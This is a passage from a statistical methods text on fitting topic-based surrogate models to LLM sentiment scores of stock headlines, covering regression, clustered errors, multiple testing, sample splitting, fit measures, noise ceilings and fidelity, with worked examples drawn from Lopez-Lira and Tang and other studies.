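The score columns show how each LLM rates headlines on a topic. Convertible notes, for example, are loans that the lender can turn into shares. GPT-4 scores headlines about them higher than unclassified headlines of the same similarity, while GPT-3.5 scores them slightly lower. The performance columns show how well the ratings matched the price moves that followed. A score of −1 before a fall of 3 per cent gives a performance of +3, and the same score before a rise of 3 per cent gives −3. GPT-4 rated reverse splits very low, and its performance on them was 4.5 points above the baseline.

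Performance depends on the size of the price moves as well as the LLM's accuracy. An LLM that gets the direction right 60 per cent of the time averages 0.2 points if the stocks move by 1 per cent and 2 points if they move by 10 per cent. A single large move can also dominate the average of a small topic. The highest daily return in the data was 359 per cent, and one return of that size would shift the average of the reverse-split topic, which has about 200 headlines, by about 1.8 points.

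It takes some care to work out *why* performance on a topic is poor. Within a topic, average performance splits into two parts:

$$\overline{sr} = \bar{s}\,\bar{r} + \text{cov}(s, r),$$

where $r$ is the return. The first part is negative if the LLM leans the wrong way on the topic as a whole. The second is negative if it leans the wrong way when it tells one headline in the topic from another. Lopez-Lira and Tang say that GPT-4 rates executive transactions too negatively, since both its score and its performance are below the baseline there. That is a claim about the first part, and it requires the topic's average return, which their table does not include. Regressing the returns themselves on the same topics would supply it.

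#### Subtracting one LLM from another

The difference columns in the table are, up to rounding, what a reader gets by subtracting the coefficients. This always holds if the documents and the regressors are the same. Let $X$ be the matrix with a column for the intercept, one for each topic and one for any control. The least-squares coefficients are $(X'X)^{-1}X's$, which is linear in the scores, so

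$$(X'X)^{-1}X'(s^{A} - s^{B}) = (X'X)^{-1}X's^{A} - (X'X)^{-1}X's^{B}.$$

For share repurchases, 0.498 minus 0.600 is −0.102, while the table lists −0.103. The identity fails if one LLM refuses some documents and the analyst drops them only from that LLM's regression.

The regression on the differences is still worth running because its standard errors can't be found by subtracting those of the two separate regressions. On cloud partnerships, neither LLM's performance differs significantly from its baseline, but the difference between the two LLMs, −0.154, is significant at the 0.001 level. This can happen because the LLMs give many headlines the same score, and on those headlines the day's return cancels out of the difference, however large it is.

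The choice of headlines may favour GPT-4 in this comparison. Over all 134,129 headlines in the study, GPT-4's scores have a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.74. The average squared score is therefore 0.74² + 0.32², or 0.65, which is also the share of scores that are not neutral. The topic analysis covers 87,699 headlines, also 65 per cent of the total, so Lopez-Lira and Tang seem to have dropped the headlines that GPT-4 rated neutral. GPT-3.5 could still score the remaining headlines 0, which earns nothing, and any headline that only GPT-3.5 rated positive or negative is missing. GPT-4's average lead of about a tenth of a percentage point per headline may partly reflect this.

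### How certain a coefficient is

If the aim is only to describe the scores in one dataset, the group means are exact and need no standard errors. The coefficients become uncertain when the analyst generalizes them to other headlines of the same kind, such as next year's.

In the 100-headline example, the variance of a ±1 score is one minus the squared mean, and the standard error of the buyback coefficient is

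$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.8^2}{30} + \frac{1-0.2^2}{50}} \approx 0.18.$$

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 0.95 if the 30 buyback headlines' scores are independent. If the headlines came from five companies with six headlines each, and scores for the same company had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the buyback mean would grow by a factor of $1 + (6-1) \times 0.5 = 3.5$, and the interval would widen to between 0.12 and 1.08.

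Clustered standard errors allow for this by letting the errors of related documents move together. Lopez-Lira and Tang clustered by firm and by date, which combines three estimates of the variance:

$$V = V_{\text{firm}} + V_{\text{date}} - V_{\text{firm and date}}.$$

The subtraction avoids counting pairs of headlines about the same firm on the same day twice. For the scores, the date matters mainly when several outlets report one event in similar words. The date matters far more for performance, because most stocks fall together on a bad day, making many positive scores look wrong at once.

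Clustering by firm can fail badly for a topic that consists of one company's news. The formula adds up the errors within each firm and squares the total. Least squares forces the errors in every topic to sum to zero, so if one firm supplies the whole topic, the total is zero and the formula captures almost none of the topic's uncertainty. This may have happened with the "fitness equipment" topic, whose material points to Peloton. Its 120 headlines have a coefficient of −0.058 on the difference in scores, with a p-value below 0.001, which implies a standard error under 0.018. The director transactions topic has about 750 headlines, but its coefficient of −0.031 is not significant even at the 10 per cent level, so its standard error must be larger. A topic with a sixth of the headlines should not have the smaller standard error. If "fitness equipment" really is a one-company topic, its significance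 stars mean very little, and no standard error could show how GPT-4 would treat other makers of exercise bikes.

### Many tests at once

With sixty topics, there are sixty tests for each target. If no topic made any difference, about three would still be significant at the 5 per cent level, and if the tests were independent, at least one would be significant 95 per cent of the time.

Lopez-Lira and Tang show a topic only if it is significant for GPT-4's performance or for the difference in performance between the two LLMs. Those two columns involve 120 tests on the headline topics, of which about six would be significant by chance. They report thirteen. Some of the thirteen are probably real, but it would be unwise to draw a conclusion from each. Four are significant at the 0.001 level, where chance would produce 0.12 on average. These are GPT-4's performance on director transactions, share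 repurchases and reverse splits, and the difference between the LLMs on cloud partnerships. The weaker results, such as those for executive transactions and convertible notes, need more support.

A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 120 tests at the 0.05 level, a result needs a p-value below about 0.0004. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It suits a list of topics better, since one mistake in a list of twenty does limited harm.

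Showing only the significant topics also means that the reported coefficients tend to be exaggerated, because chance helped some of them reach significance. And because the topics were filtered by performance, the table can't be used to rank topics by their effect on GPT-4's scores. A topic with a very large effect on the score but ordinary performance would be among the fifty left out.

### Finding topics and testing them on the same texts

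Corrections for multiple tests cover the tests an analyst reports, but not versions of the topics the analyst tried and discarded. In *How to make causal inferences using texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) analyse this problem for experiments in which text is the treatment or the outcome. They call the rule that turns texts into categories the codebook function, $g$, and identify two difficulties when researchers derive $g$ from the same documents they use to estimate effects.

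One problem is that the categories depend on the sample. In a toy experiment, four people write about a candidate's morals or about polarization if they are treated, and about taxes or immigration if they are not. The researcher sees two categories or four, depending on which two people are treated. In runs where nobody mentions polarization, there is no estimate for that category, so the estimator's bias is undefined. A topic surrogate has the same problem when another year's headlines produce different clusters.

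The other problem is overfitting. Analysts refine their categories until the categories look sensible, and there are so many ways to group documents that some grouping will produce a striking result by chance. Egami and colleagues add that people can easily justify a grouping afterwards, so checking that the topics make sense is not enough to guard against overfitting.

How much of this applies to topic surrogates depends on how the analyst works. BERTopic doesn't use the scores, so a single run with settings chosen in advance can't adapt its clusters to quirks in them. But an analyst who tries minimum cluster sizes of 50, 100 and 200, looks at the coefficients each time and keeps the most interesting set has used the scores to choose the topics, which may then reflect those quirks.

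#### Splitting the sample

As a remedy, Egami and colleagues recommend randomly dividing the documents into a training set and a test set, half and half by default, before doing anything else. For a topic surrogate, the steps would be as follows.

1. Fit the topic model on the training headlines as often as necessary, looking at the coefficients if that helps.
2. Read headlines from each topic, settle the labels and write down which coefficients to test and how to correct for multiple tests.
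3. Freeze the topic model and use it to assign the test headlines to topics.
4. Run the regression once, on the test headlines only.
5. Read some of the test headlines to see whether the labels still fit, without changing anything.

If the same story appears under several near-identical headlines, it would be better to split the data by company or date, so that copies don't end up in both the training and test sets.

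The hardest rule to follow is the ban on returning to earlier steps. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) give an example in the preprint of *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*. They asked 1,000 people whether an immigrant who had entered the United States illegally should go to prison, and why, and fitted topics to half of the written answers. On the test half, they found that some of their labels were wrong because they had forced the topics into three categories chosen beforehand. Relabelling would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they recruited another 1,000 people, and two team members labelled the topics independently before anyone opened the new test set. Someone who discovered only at step 5 that the "hotel" topic was about insider share purchases would face the same problem.

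Splitting also reduces precision. With half the data, standard errors are about 40 per cent larger, and the topic model has less text to fit. Many of the smaller stock-news topics would fall below the minimum of 100 headlines in a half sample unless the analyst lowered it. The split need not be equal, however. In the preprint's second application, Egami and colleagues had 113,424 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and asked which features of a complaint led to a timely response from the company. They used 10 per cent of the complaints to find the features and 90 per cent to estimate their effects. Their method looked for features that predicted both the text and the responses, so testing on the same complaints would have been especially misleading.

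One way to avoid wasting data is to swap the halves. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) describes training a simple text classifier on one half, estimating an effect on the other, then reversing the roles and averaging the two estimates. This works for a single effect that means the same thing in both rounds, but the two halves will produce different topics, so the analyst would have to decide which topics match before averaging their coefficients.

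Sample splitting is just as useful when an LLM proposes the themes. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) had Google's Gemini suggest how two groups of academic abstracts differed, using only training texts. A member of the team then rated held-out abstracts on the suggested themes. Their procedure has the rater work before learning which group each text belongs to. They also propose archiving the themes publicly before opening the held-out data, which commits the researcher to those themes even if the LLM would give different ones when run again. Applied to headlines grouped by scores of +1 and −1, the same procedure would yield a short list of tested themes for a surrogate.

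### Errors in the indicators

Sample splitting does not help if the topic assignments are wrong. Suppose a tenth of the headlines in the buyback topic are ordinary news with a mean score of 0.2, while true buyback headlines average 0.8. The topic's mean is then 0.74, and the coefficient is 0.54 instead of 0.6. More data would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.54.

Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, prove a general version of this. When researchers treat machine-made labels or topic shares as ordinary data, the confidence intervals have about the right width but the wrong centre. For labels, the bias is roughly proportional to the rate of false positives. For topic shares estimated from word counts, as in LDA, it is proportional to the average of one over the document length, so it is larger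 for short texts such as headlines. To compare this bias with sampling error, they multiply that average by the square root of the number of documents, and they report values between 1 and 20 for some widely used datasets. With 87,699 headlines of about twelve words, the figure would be around 25.

The bias can matter even with a good classifier. When Battaglia and colleagues re-examined wages in job advertisements that an accurate language model had labelled as remote or not, most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected confidence intervals. Their correction for labels needs an estimate of the false-positive rate, which a researcher can get by hand-checking a fairly small sample. The error also biases the coefficients of control variables that are correlated with the topics.

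Whether any of this counts as error depends on what the topic indicator is meant to measure. If "topic 14" means only the headlines that HDBSCAN put in cluster 14, the indicator is correct by definition. It can be wrong only as a measure of something else, such as share buybacks. But readers care about buybacks, and the labels make them likely to interpret the coefficients as being about buybacks.

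### When a plain linear fit is not enough

Logistic regression, which models the log of the odds of a positive score, is the standard choice when scores are +1 or −1. If the only predictors are mutually exclusive topic indicators, it makes the same predictions as linear regression, since both reproduce the group shares of 60, 90 and 15 per cent. The coefficients, however, are on a different scale. The odds of a positive score are 1.5 for unclassified headlines and 9 for buybacks, so the logistic coefficient for buybacks is the logarithm of 6, which is harder to explain to most people than a difference of 30 percentage points.

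Linear and logistic regression give different predictions once there is a control variable, because a linear prediction can fall outside the possible range. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's regression, the predicted GPT-4 score for a share repurchase is 0.796 plus 0.535 times the similarity, which exceeds 1 once the similarity passes 0.38. Logistic regression is better if the analyst needs sensible predictions for individual headlines, but a topic's coefficient has no finite value if all its headlines receive the same score.

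Ordinal regression suits scores with three or more ordered levels. A linear fit assumes that the step from −1 to 0 is as large as the step from 0 to +1. An ordered logistic model estimates the cut-off points $c_j$ from the data instead:

$$P(s_i \le j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left(c_j - \sum_k b_k T_{ik}\right)\right)}, \qquad j = -1, 0.$$

It still assumes that each topic pushes scores in only one direction. If the LLM rates half the headlines in a topic +1 and half −1, while unclassified headlines are mostly neutral, the topic moves scores away from neutral in both directions. A multinomial model can represent this because it has separate coefficients for positive and negative scores.

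A penalty helps when there are many small topics. Ridge regression adds $\lambda \sum_k b_k^2$ to the sum of squared errors, which pulls coefficients towards zero. For exclusive topics and a given intercept, the result is

$$b_k = \frac{n_k}{n_k + \lambda}\,(\bar{s}_k - a),$$

where $n_k$ is the number of headlines in the topic. With $\lambda = 100$, a topic of 100 headlines keeps half its difference from the baseline and a topic of 10,000 keeps 99 per cent. The lasso, which penalizes absolute values, sets some coefficients to exactly zero and so gives a shorter list. In both cases the coefficients are no longer plain differences between averages, and the usual p-values don't apply. The subtraction rule for two LLMs survives ridge regression if $\lambda$ is the same, but not the lasso.

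An interaction term lets the effect of one variable depend on another. Lopez-Lira and Tang used one when they regressed next-day returns on GPT-4's score. A one-point increase in the score was associated with a return 0.102 percentage points higher for most stocks, but the interaction added 0.586 for the smallest companies, for a total of 0.688. A surrogate could include the product of "share repurchase" and "small company" to test whether buybacks raise GPT-4's score more at small firms. The share repurchase topic has 533 headlines, which is enough for one or two such interactions.

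A regression can't estimate an interaction between two HDBSCAN topics, because no headline belongs to both, so the product of their indicators is always zero. To learn how an LLM scores a buyback announced alongside falling profits, the analyst needs features that can occur together. Egami and colleagues prefer such features when text is the treatment, since a researcher can't raise one topic share while holding all the others constant.

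## Measuring how well the surrogate fits

A regression returns coefficients even when topics are only weakly related to the scores. If an LLM scored headlines almost entirely on tone, the buyback coefficient would still be a correct difference between two averages, but it would explain little of how the LLM scores headlines. Measures of fit show how much of the variation in scores the topics explain.

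### R-squared

R-squared compares the surrogate's errors with those of a cruder rule that predicts the overall average for every headline. With $\hat{s}_i$ for the surrogate's prediction and $\bar{s}$ for the overall average,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \hat{s}_i)^2}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}.$$

In the example of 100 headlines, the LLM scores 60 of them +1 and 40 of them −1, so the average is 0.2. The denominator, the total sum of squares, is 60 × 0.8² + 40 × 1.2² = 96. The surrogate predicts the three group means of 0.2, 0.8 and −0.7, and its squared errors add up to 69. R-squared is therefore 1 − 69/96, or 0.28.

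The difference between 96 and 69 is the between-topic sum of squares, which measures how far the group means lie from the overall mean:

$$50(0.2-0.2)^2 + 30(0.8-0.2)^2 + 20(-0.7-0.2)^2 = 0 + 10.8 + 16.2 = 27.$$

Topic indicators alone can't account for more than 27, because the group means are already the best predictions they allow. Even a neural network trained on the indicators would have the same limit. The surrogate needs other features to account for any of the 69 that lies within the groups.

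R-squared also depends on the mix of documents. With 50 reverse splits instead of 20 and the same group means, R-squared would rise to 0.35, although the surrogate's prediction for each topic would stay the same. The mean squared error is less sensitive to the mix. It is 69/100 = 0.69 here and would fall only to 0.65. But it is in squared score units, so a reader can't compare its value on a scale from −1 to +1 with its value on a scale from 0 to 100.

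Adding topics never lowers R-squared on the data used for fitting, even if the topics are random. Adjusted R-squared charges for each of the $k$ topics:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-k-1}.$$

With 100 headlines and two topics, it is 0.27. The correction matters more when there are many topics and few documents. Sixty random topics would produce an R-squared of about 0.06 on 1,000 documents, and the adjustment would bring that to roughly zero. On the 87,699 stock-news headlines, sixty random topics would produce less than 0.001. The formula can't correct for sets of topics that the analyst tried and discarded.

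### Agreement rate

The agreement rate, which Craven and Shavlik called fidelity, is the percentage of answers on which the surrogate and the LLM match. For scores of +1 and −1, the analyst can compare the sign of the surrogate's prediction with the sign of the LLM's score. The surrogate predicts a positive score for unclassified and buyback headlines and a negative one for reverse splits, so it agrees with the LLM on 30 + 27 + 17 = 74 headlines, compared with 60 for always guessing positive.

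All 14 headlines gained are about reverse splits, where the surrogate gets 17 right instead of 3. Buybacks account for 10.8 of the between-topic sum of squares of 27, but they add nothing to the gain because the guess for them was already positive. The agreement rate therefore does not show the difference between a topic that the LLM rates positive 60 per cent of the time and one that it rates positive 90 per cent.

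Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance. The surrogate predicts +1 for 80 per cent of the headlines and the LLM gives +1 to 60 per cent, so they would agree on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56 per cent of headlines by chance. They actually agree on 74 per cent, so kappa is (0.74 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or 0.41, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

For longer scales, such as 0 to 100, exact agreement is too strict. Seppäläinen and colleagues use coverage, the share of items that an explanation reproduces within a chosen tolerance. The choice of tolerance can greatly change the result. On the 100 headlines, coverage is 74 per cent with a tolerance of 1 but only 44 per cent with a tolerance of 0.5, because a prediction of 0.2 is not within 0.5 of +1 or −1.

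### Testing on new headlines

All these figures come from the same headlines that produced the coefficients, so they make the surrogate's fit look better than it is. As with the coefficients, the remedy is a separate test set. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) recommends the same for models that predict brain activity from features of what a person sees or hears.

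Suppose the LLM scores a second batch of headlines and rates as positive 28 of 50 unclassified headlines, 24 of 30 about buybacks and 5 of 20 about reverse splits. The mean scores for the three groups are now 0.12, 0.6 and −0.5, while the surrogate still predicts 0.2, 0.8 and −0.7.

| Measure | Original headlines | New headlines |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Mean squared error | 0.69 | 0.86 |
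| Sign agreement | 74% | 67% |
| Always guessing positive | 60% | 57% |

Refitting the regression to the new batch would raise its R-squared only to 0.15. Most of the drop therefore occurs because the topics differ less in the new batch, and only a little because the old coefficients no longer fit.

Out-of-sample R-squared is negative when the surrogate predicts worse than the plain average. Work on local explanations uses the same formula. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) compute R-squared on slightly altered copies of one data point, then average the scores over many points. A local R-squared of 0.9 is therefore much easier to reach than 0.9 over a whole dataset.

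Some analysts instead report the squared correlation between predictions and scores. It equals R-squared for an ordinary regression on the data used to fit it, but on new data it is unaffected by a constant shift in the scores. A new version of an LLM can cause a large shift. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve LLMs score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A surrogate fitted to Sonnet 4.5's scores would therefore overpredict Sonnet 4.6's by about 133 points on average, which would lower R-squared but not the squared correlation.

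Dupré la Tour and colleagues shuffle the predictions many times and recompute R-squared after each shuffle to find out what chance alone would produce. They call the resulting threshold the noise floor. A surrogate can exceed it and still explain very little, because with tens of thousands of headlines an R-squared of 0.001 would be enough.

### The noise ceiling

An R-squared of 1 may be out of reach for any surrogate, because an LLM can give the same headline different scores on different runs. Let $f(x)$ be the average score the LLM would give text $x$ over endless runs, and let $\varepsilon$ be the deviation on a particular run, so that $s = f(x) + \varepsilon$. If the deviations are independent from run to run, two runs share only the variance of $f$, and their correlation is

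$$\text{corr}(s_1, s_2) = \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{\text{Var}(f) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

The best possible prediction of a single run from the text is $f(x)$ itself. Its errors are the deviations, so its R-squared is

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\varepsilon)}{\text{Var}(f) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)},$$

which is the same number. The correlation between two runs, called the reliability, is therefore the noise ceiling, and an analyst should not square it. It is easy to slip here because the ceiling on a surrogate's *correlation* with the scores is the square root of the reliability. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares models with human ratings, uses that version.

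A topic surrogate with an R-squared of 0.35 on scores with a reliability of 0.90 accounts for 0.35/0.90, or 39 per cent, of the repeatable variance. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* describes the same conversion for brain recordings, from a percentage of the total variance to a percentage of the possible variance. The surrogate leaves 65 per cent of the total variance unexplained, of which 10 points are noise and 55 are consistent behaviour that the topics miss.

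The ceiling can be lower than the agreement between runs suggests. If an LLM's usual answer were positive for 60 per cent of headlines, and it gave its usual answer to each headline 95 per cent of the time, two runs would agree on about 90 per cent of the headlines, but their correlation would be 0.80.

Averaging several runs raises the ceiling. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of $n$ runs with single-run reliability $\rho$ has a reliability of

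$$\frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Averaging the scores over three runs raises their reliability from 0.90 to 0.96. The surrogate's R-squared would rise in proportion, from 0.35 to about 0.37, even though the topics stay the same. A reader who compares two surrogates therefore needs to know how many runs went into each set of scores.

Subtracting one LLM's scores from another's lowers the ceiling on R-squared, often by a lot. If the two sets of scores have equal variance, the same reliability $\rho$ and a correlation of $r$, the reliability of their difference is $(\rho - r)/(1 - r)$. With $\rho = 0.90$ and $r = 0.70$, it is 0.67. The subtraction removes much of what the LLMs have in common but keeps the noise of both. A regression on the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could therefore have a low R-squared even if topics explained most of their repeatable disagreement.

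The derivation assumes that the surrogate's features come from the text alone. If the features are noisy too, the ceiling has to account for their noise. *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs* does this when predicting activity in one part of the brain from noisy recordings of another. Lopez-Lira and Tang's similarity control raises a different problem because it uses GPT's explanation, which may share some noise with the score from the same run. A surrogate that includes this control could in principle exceed the ceiling.

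### How repeatable LLM scores are

Studies of repeated scoring give a wide range of ceilings. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) had GPT-4.1 read baseball fans' accounts of a day at the ballpark and predict each fan's rating from 0 to 10. On about 11,000 texts, the correlation between runs was 0.992, so there was almost no noise between runs. The team used the platform of Dimension Labs, a company with an interest in showing that such scores are dependable, but other results are similar. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found that repeated scores from each of three GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3 Flash Preview agreed at a kappa of 0.89 to 0.97.

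Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found much lower reliabilities. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each scored 58 answers on a scale of 1 to 10, fifty times per answer, and their reliabilities were 0.58 and 0.77. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 for the two sets. When documents differ little in quality, small fluctuations between repeated scores make up a large share of the variance. Reliability therefore depends on both the LLM and the documents, so an analyst has to measure it by having the LLM score at least a sample of the documents twice.

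Much of the noise comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly an LLM picks its words. At a temperature of 0.7, nine of Sunkavalli's twelve LLMs reached a reliability of 0.80 or more with one run, and the other three needed two. At temperature 0, the cheapest models had reliabilities between 0.90 and 1.00.

The ceiling can be 1 even if people couldn't describe everything the LLM does. At temperature 0, an odd reaction to one word repeats on every run, so it counts as explainable even if it fits no general pattern. Repeated runs also use the same prompt, so they don't measure how much the output depends on the prompt's wording. When Yagubyan asked the two models to choose between answers, switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

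### What the topics miss

The noise ceiling shows how large the gap is but not what causes it. To investigate the cause, the analyst can fit a flexible surrogate to the same scores, such as a ridge regression on embeddings or word counts, and evaluate both surrogates on the same test headlines. The analyst doesn't need to interpret the flexible model's coefficients, because the model is used only to measure how much a less restricted model can predict.

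Suppose the topics reach an R-squared of 0.35, the embeddings reach 0.70 and the ceiling is 0.90. Then 35% of the variance is predictable from the text but lost when the analyst reduces the text to topics. Another 20% is repeatable, but neither model explains it. If the embeddings had reached only 0.37, finer topics would probably not help much, and the missing variance would have to come from something embeddings represent poorly, such as numbers or negation. The embedding model's R-squared is only a lower bound on what the text can explain, because a better model might explain more.

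The analyst can also use the comparison to choose which headlines to read. Within a topic, only the flexible surrogate's predictions vary. In the topics where they vary most, the analyst can read the headlines with the highest and lowest predictions. In the stock-news topic that mixes "share rise" with "share drop", one group would probably report rises and the other falls, which would suggest adding a feature for the direction of the price move.

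The model with the lower R-squared may still capture predictive information that the other misses, so Dupré la Tour and colleagues also fit a joint model on both sets of features. If adding topics to the embeddings doesn't improve the test R-squared, the topics are a readable summary of part of what the embeddings already predict.

### Fidelity before interpretation

In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) argue that researchers should establish a surrogate's fidelity before interpreting it. They studied answers to three writing prompts by American pupils in grades 6 and 8, with 12,683 to 12,970 answers per prompt. Each answer had human scores for two traits, Expression and Conventions. Hemenway and Wolfe trained a separate DeBERTa model, a language model that here outputs a score instead of text, for each combination of prompt and trait.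 The six models' scores agreed well with the human scores, with weighted kappas of about 0.78 to 0.89.

They then set the human scores aside and tried four ways of reproducing DeBERTa's scores from 61 measurable features of the writing, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, clauses per sentence and punctuation errors.

| Approach | What the surrogate used | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-driven | Averages of six groups chosen in advance | 0.33–0.57 |
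| Hierarchical | Averages of three to ten clusters of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 |
| Factor analysis | Up to eight statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 |
| Random forest | All 61 features, in 100 decision trees | 0.81–0.95 |

The random forest had the highest R-squared in all six cases, and on a harder test. It was scored on the 20 per cent of answers held out from training, while the linear regressions used for the other three approaches were scored on the answers they were fitted to. The forest can represent curves and interactions, and it also keeps the features separate. Hemenway and Wolfe acknowledge that they can't tell which of these properties explains the higher R-squared. A linear regression on all 61 features would have helped to show which one did.

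Their argument follows from the gap in the table. Had they chosen the theory-driven groups because they were easy to read, they would have been interpreting a model that left between 43 and 67 per cent of the variance in DeBERTa's scores unexplained. This result is a concern for topic surrogates, which also reduce a text to membership of a few groups. But the rule led Hemenway and Wolfe to a forest of a hundred trees, which nobody can read, so they had to explain it with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features. They stress that the SHAP values describe the forest directly and DeBERTa only as far as the forest matches it. They set no minimum R-squared for interpretation.

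High fidelity did not establish what the models were scoring. The most important feature in all six forests was "cohesion strength", which combines the overlap of words between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences, so it partly measures length. For Expression, features that matched the scoring guide accounted for 90 to 95 per cent of the importance of the top 15 features. For Conventions, which covers grammar and mechanics, they accounted for 12 to 18 per cent. The Conventions share may be low because the models gave higher scores to generally good writing, because the simple grammar features missed real errors, or because the matching, which one researcher did by judgement, left out valid links.

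Hemenway and Wolfe's R-squared values are a poor benchmark for topic surrogates of prompted LLMs. They explained models trained on human-scored answers to one prompt, and such a model normally gives the same text the same score every time, unlike many prompted LLMs. All the answers to one prompt also share a subject, so topic indicators would have varied much less across them than they do across stock news.

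### Fidelity and accuracy

A surrogate that closely matches an LLM may be much better or worse than the LLM at predicting real outcomes. Suppose the LLM gets the direction of the stock right for 60 of the 100 headlines, and the surrogate agrees with the LLM on 74. On each of the other 26, one of them is right. The surrogate could be right on as few as 34 of the 100 headlines, if the LLM is right on all 26, or as many as 86, if the surrogate is right on all 26.

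Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows this gap with neural networks that predict numbers. He defines the linearity score $\lambda(f)$ as the R-squared between a network's predictions and those of the linear model that best imitates it. A score near 1 means a linear model closely reproduces the network's predictions, whether or not they are correct. As a check, he trained a network on noisy data from the curve $y = x \sin x$ for $x$ between −4 and 4. The curve is symmetrical around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat. The network had an R-squared of 0.98 on the true values but a linearity score of −0.01.

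On medical insurance costs, the linear imitation of the network accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in the network's predictions, a linearity score of 0.92. Measured against the real costs, the network had an R-squared of 0.87, a linear model trained directly on the costs had 0.78, and the imitation had 0.67. Despite its high linearity score, the imitation captured none of the network's advantage over the simple linear model.

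However, the figure of 0.67 is suspiciously low. If both linear models had been fitted by least squares to the same data used to score all three models, the gap between 0.78 and 0.67 would be the part of the network's error that a linear formula could correct. Correcting it would raise the network's score from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe for insurance costs. Differences in fitting or in the test data probably account for some of the gap, and Eshbaugh gives no margins of error for these results. The main point still holds, because even an imitation that matched the direct linear model's 0.78 would score 0.09 below the network.

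His experiment on California house prices shows that a surrogate can go from less accurate than the network to more accurate while its fidelity stays the same. He trained both models on the middle 80 per cent of the income distribution, where the linearity score was about 0.65 and the network's typical error was 0.199 lower than the surrogate's. In the richest tenth, which neither model had seen, the score was again about 0.65, but the surrogate's error was 0.086 lower than the network's. The network had become much less accurate there.

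Ratings can also be repeatable without being accurate. Hong and colleagues' ratings barely changed between runs, but they correlated with the fans' ratings at 0.82 and were about a point too low on average. In Sunkavalli's study, the LLMs' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56, and averaging more runs made the LLMs' scores more consistent but did not make them accurate.

For stock news, an LLM might rate nearly all buyback headlines +1, and its forecasting success might come from the few it rates lower. A topic surrogate could then have high fidelity but miss everything that made the scores useful. Regressing performance on topics doesn't measure fidelity, because performance depends on the next day's return, which moves for many reasons that are not in the headline. The R-squared of such a regression may be tiny even when topics reproduce the scores well, and the analyst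 can't estimate the highest R-squared achievable by repetition, because trading days can't be rerun.

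## Topics taken from the model's own explanations

An analyst can build a surrogate with topics from the reasons an LLM gives for its scores, rather than from the documents, by running the topic model on those reasons and regressing the same scores on the resulting topics. Lopez-Lira and Tang did this alongside their analysis of headline topics. They prompted GPT to write YES, NO or UNKNOWN on the first line and one short sentence of explanation on the next. They deleted the answer word before fitting the topic model, because BERTopic could otherwise have grouped the explanations by answer. The fitted model had 60 topics and left 40,456 explanations unclassified.

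Headline topics describe what the news is about, while explanation topics are meant to describe how the LLM justifies its scores. For example, a December 2023 headline reported that the health insurer Cigna had dropped its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and planned a big share buyback. Asked about Humana's stock, GPT-4 answered NO, explaining that Humana might lose the premium a buyer would pay. A topic model might assign the headline to mergers or buybacks, but the premium is mentioned only in the explanation.

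For convertible notes, which GPT-4 scores highly despite performing poorly on them, the explanation topic might tell an analyst something that the headline topic alone would not. The explanation topic is called "Capital Raising for Growth", and its representative sentence is about money for growth and expansion. Neither the keywords nor the sentence mentions dilution of existing shareholders, so the explanations seem to focus on what the company could do with the money.

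### Nearly the same result twice

Explanation topics account for 34.5 per cent of the variance in GPT-4's scores, and headline topics account for 34.6 per cent. The figures are also close for GPT-3.5's scores (15.2 and 15.4 per cent) and for the difference between the two models' scores (27.8 and 27.9 per cent). Most of the topics Lopez-Lira and Tang report in either the explanation list or the headline list have a clear counterpart in the other. The coefficients below are for GPT-4's scores.

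| Headline topic | Headlines | Coefficient | Explanation topic | Explanations | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman Stock Transactions | 1,047 | 0.038 | Chairman Share Transactions | 1,035 | 0.041 |
| Strategic Cloud Partnerships | 1,032 | 0.396 | Cloud Partnerships Boost Revenue | 1,021 | 0.392 |
| Director Stock Transactions | 751 | −0.058 | Insider Confidence in Company | 741 | −0.061 |
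| Share Repurchase Announcements | 533 | 0.498 | Stock Repurchase Confidence | 551 | 0.484 |
| Convertible Senior Notes Offerings | 459 | 0.443 | Capital Raising for Growth | 487 | 0.437 |
| Reverse Stock Splits Announced | 201 | −1.137 | Impact of Reverse Stock Split | 201 | −1.140 |

GPT-4 wrote each explanation from the headline and the company's name, and usually restated the news. Topic models fitted to two wordings of the same news should find similar groups. The second analysis is therefore not independent evidence for the first, although Lopez-Lira and Tang find the agreement between the two reassuring.

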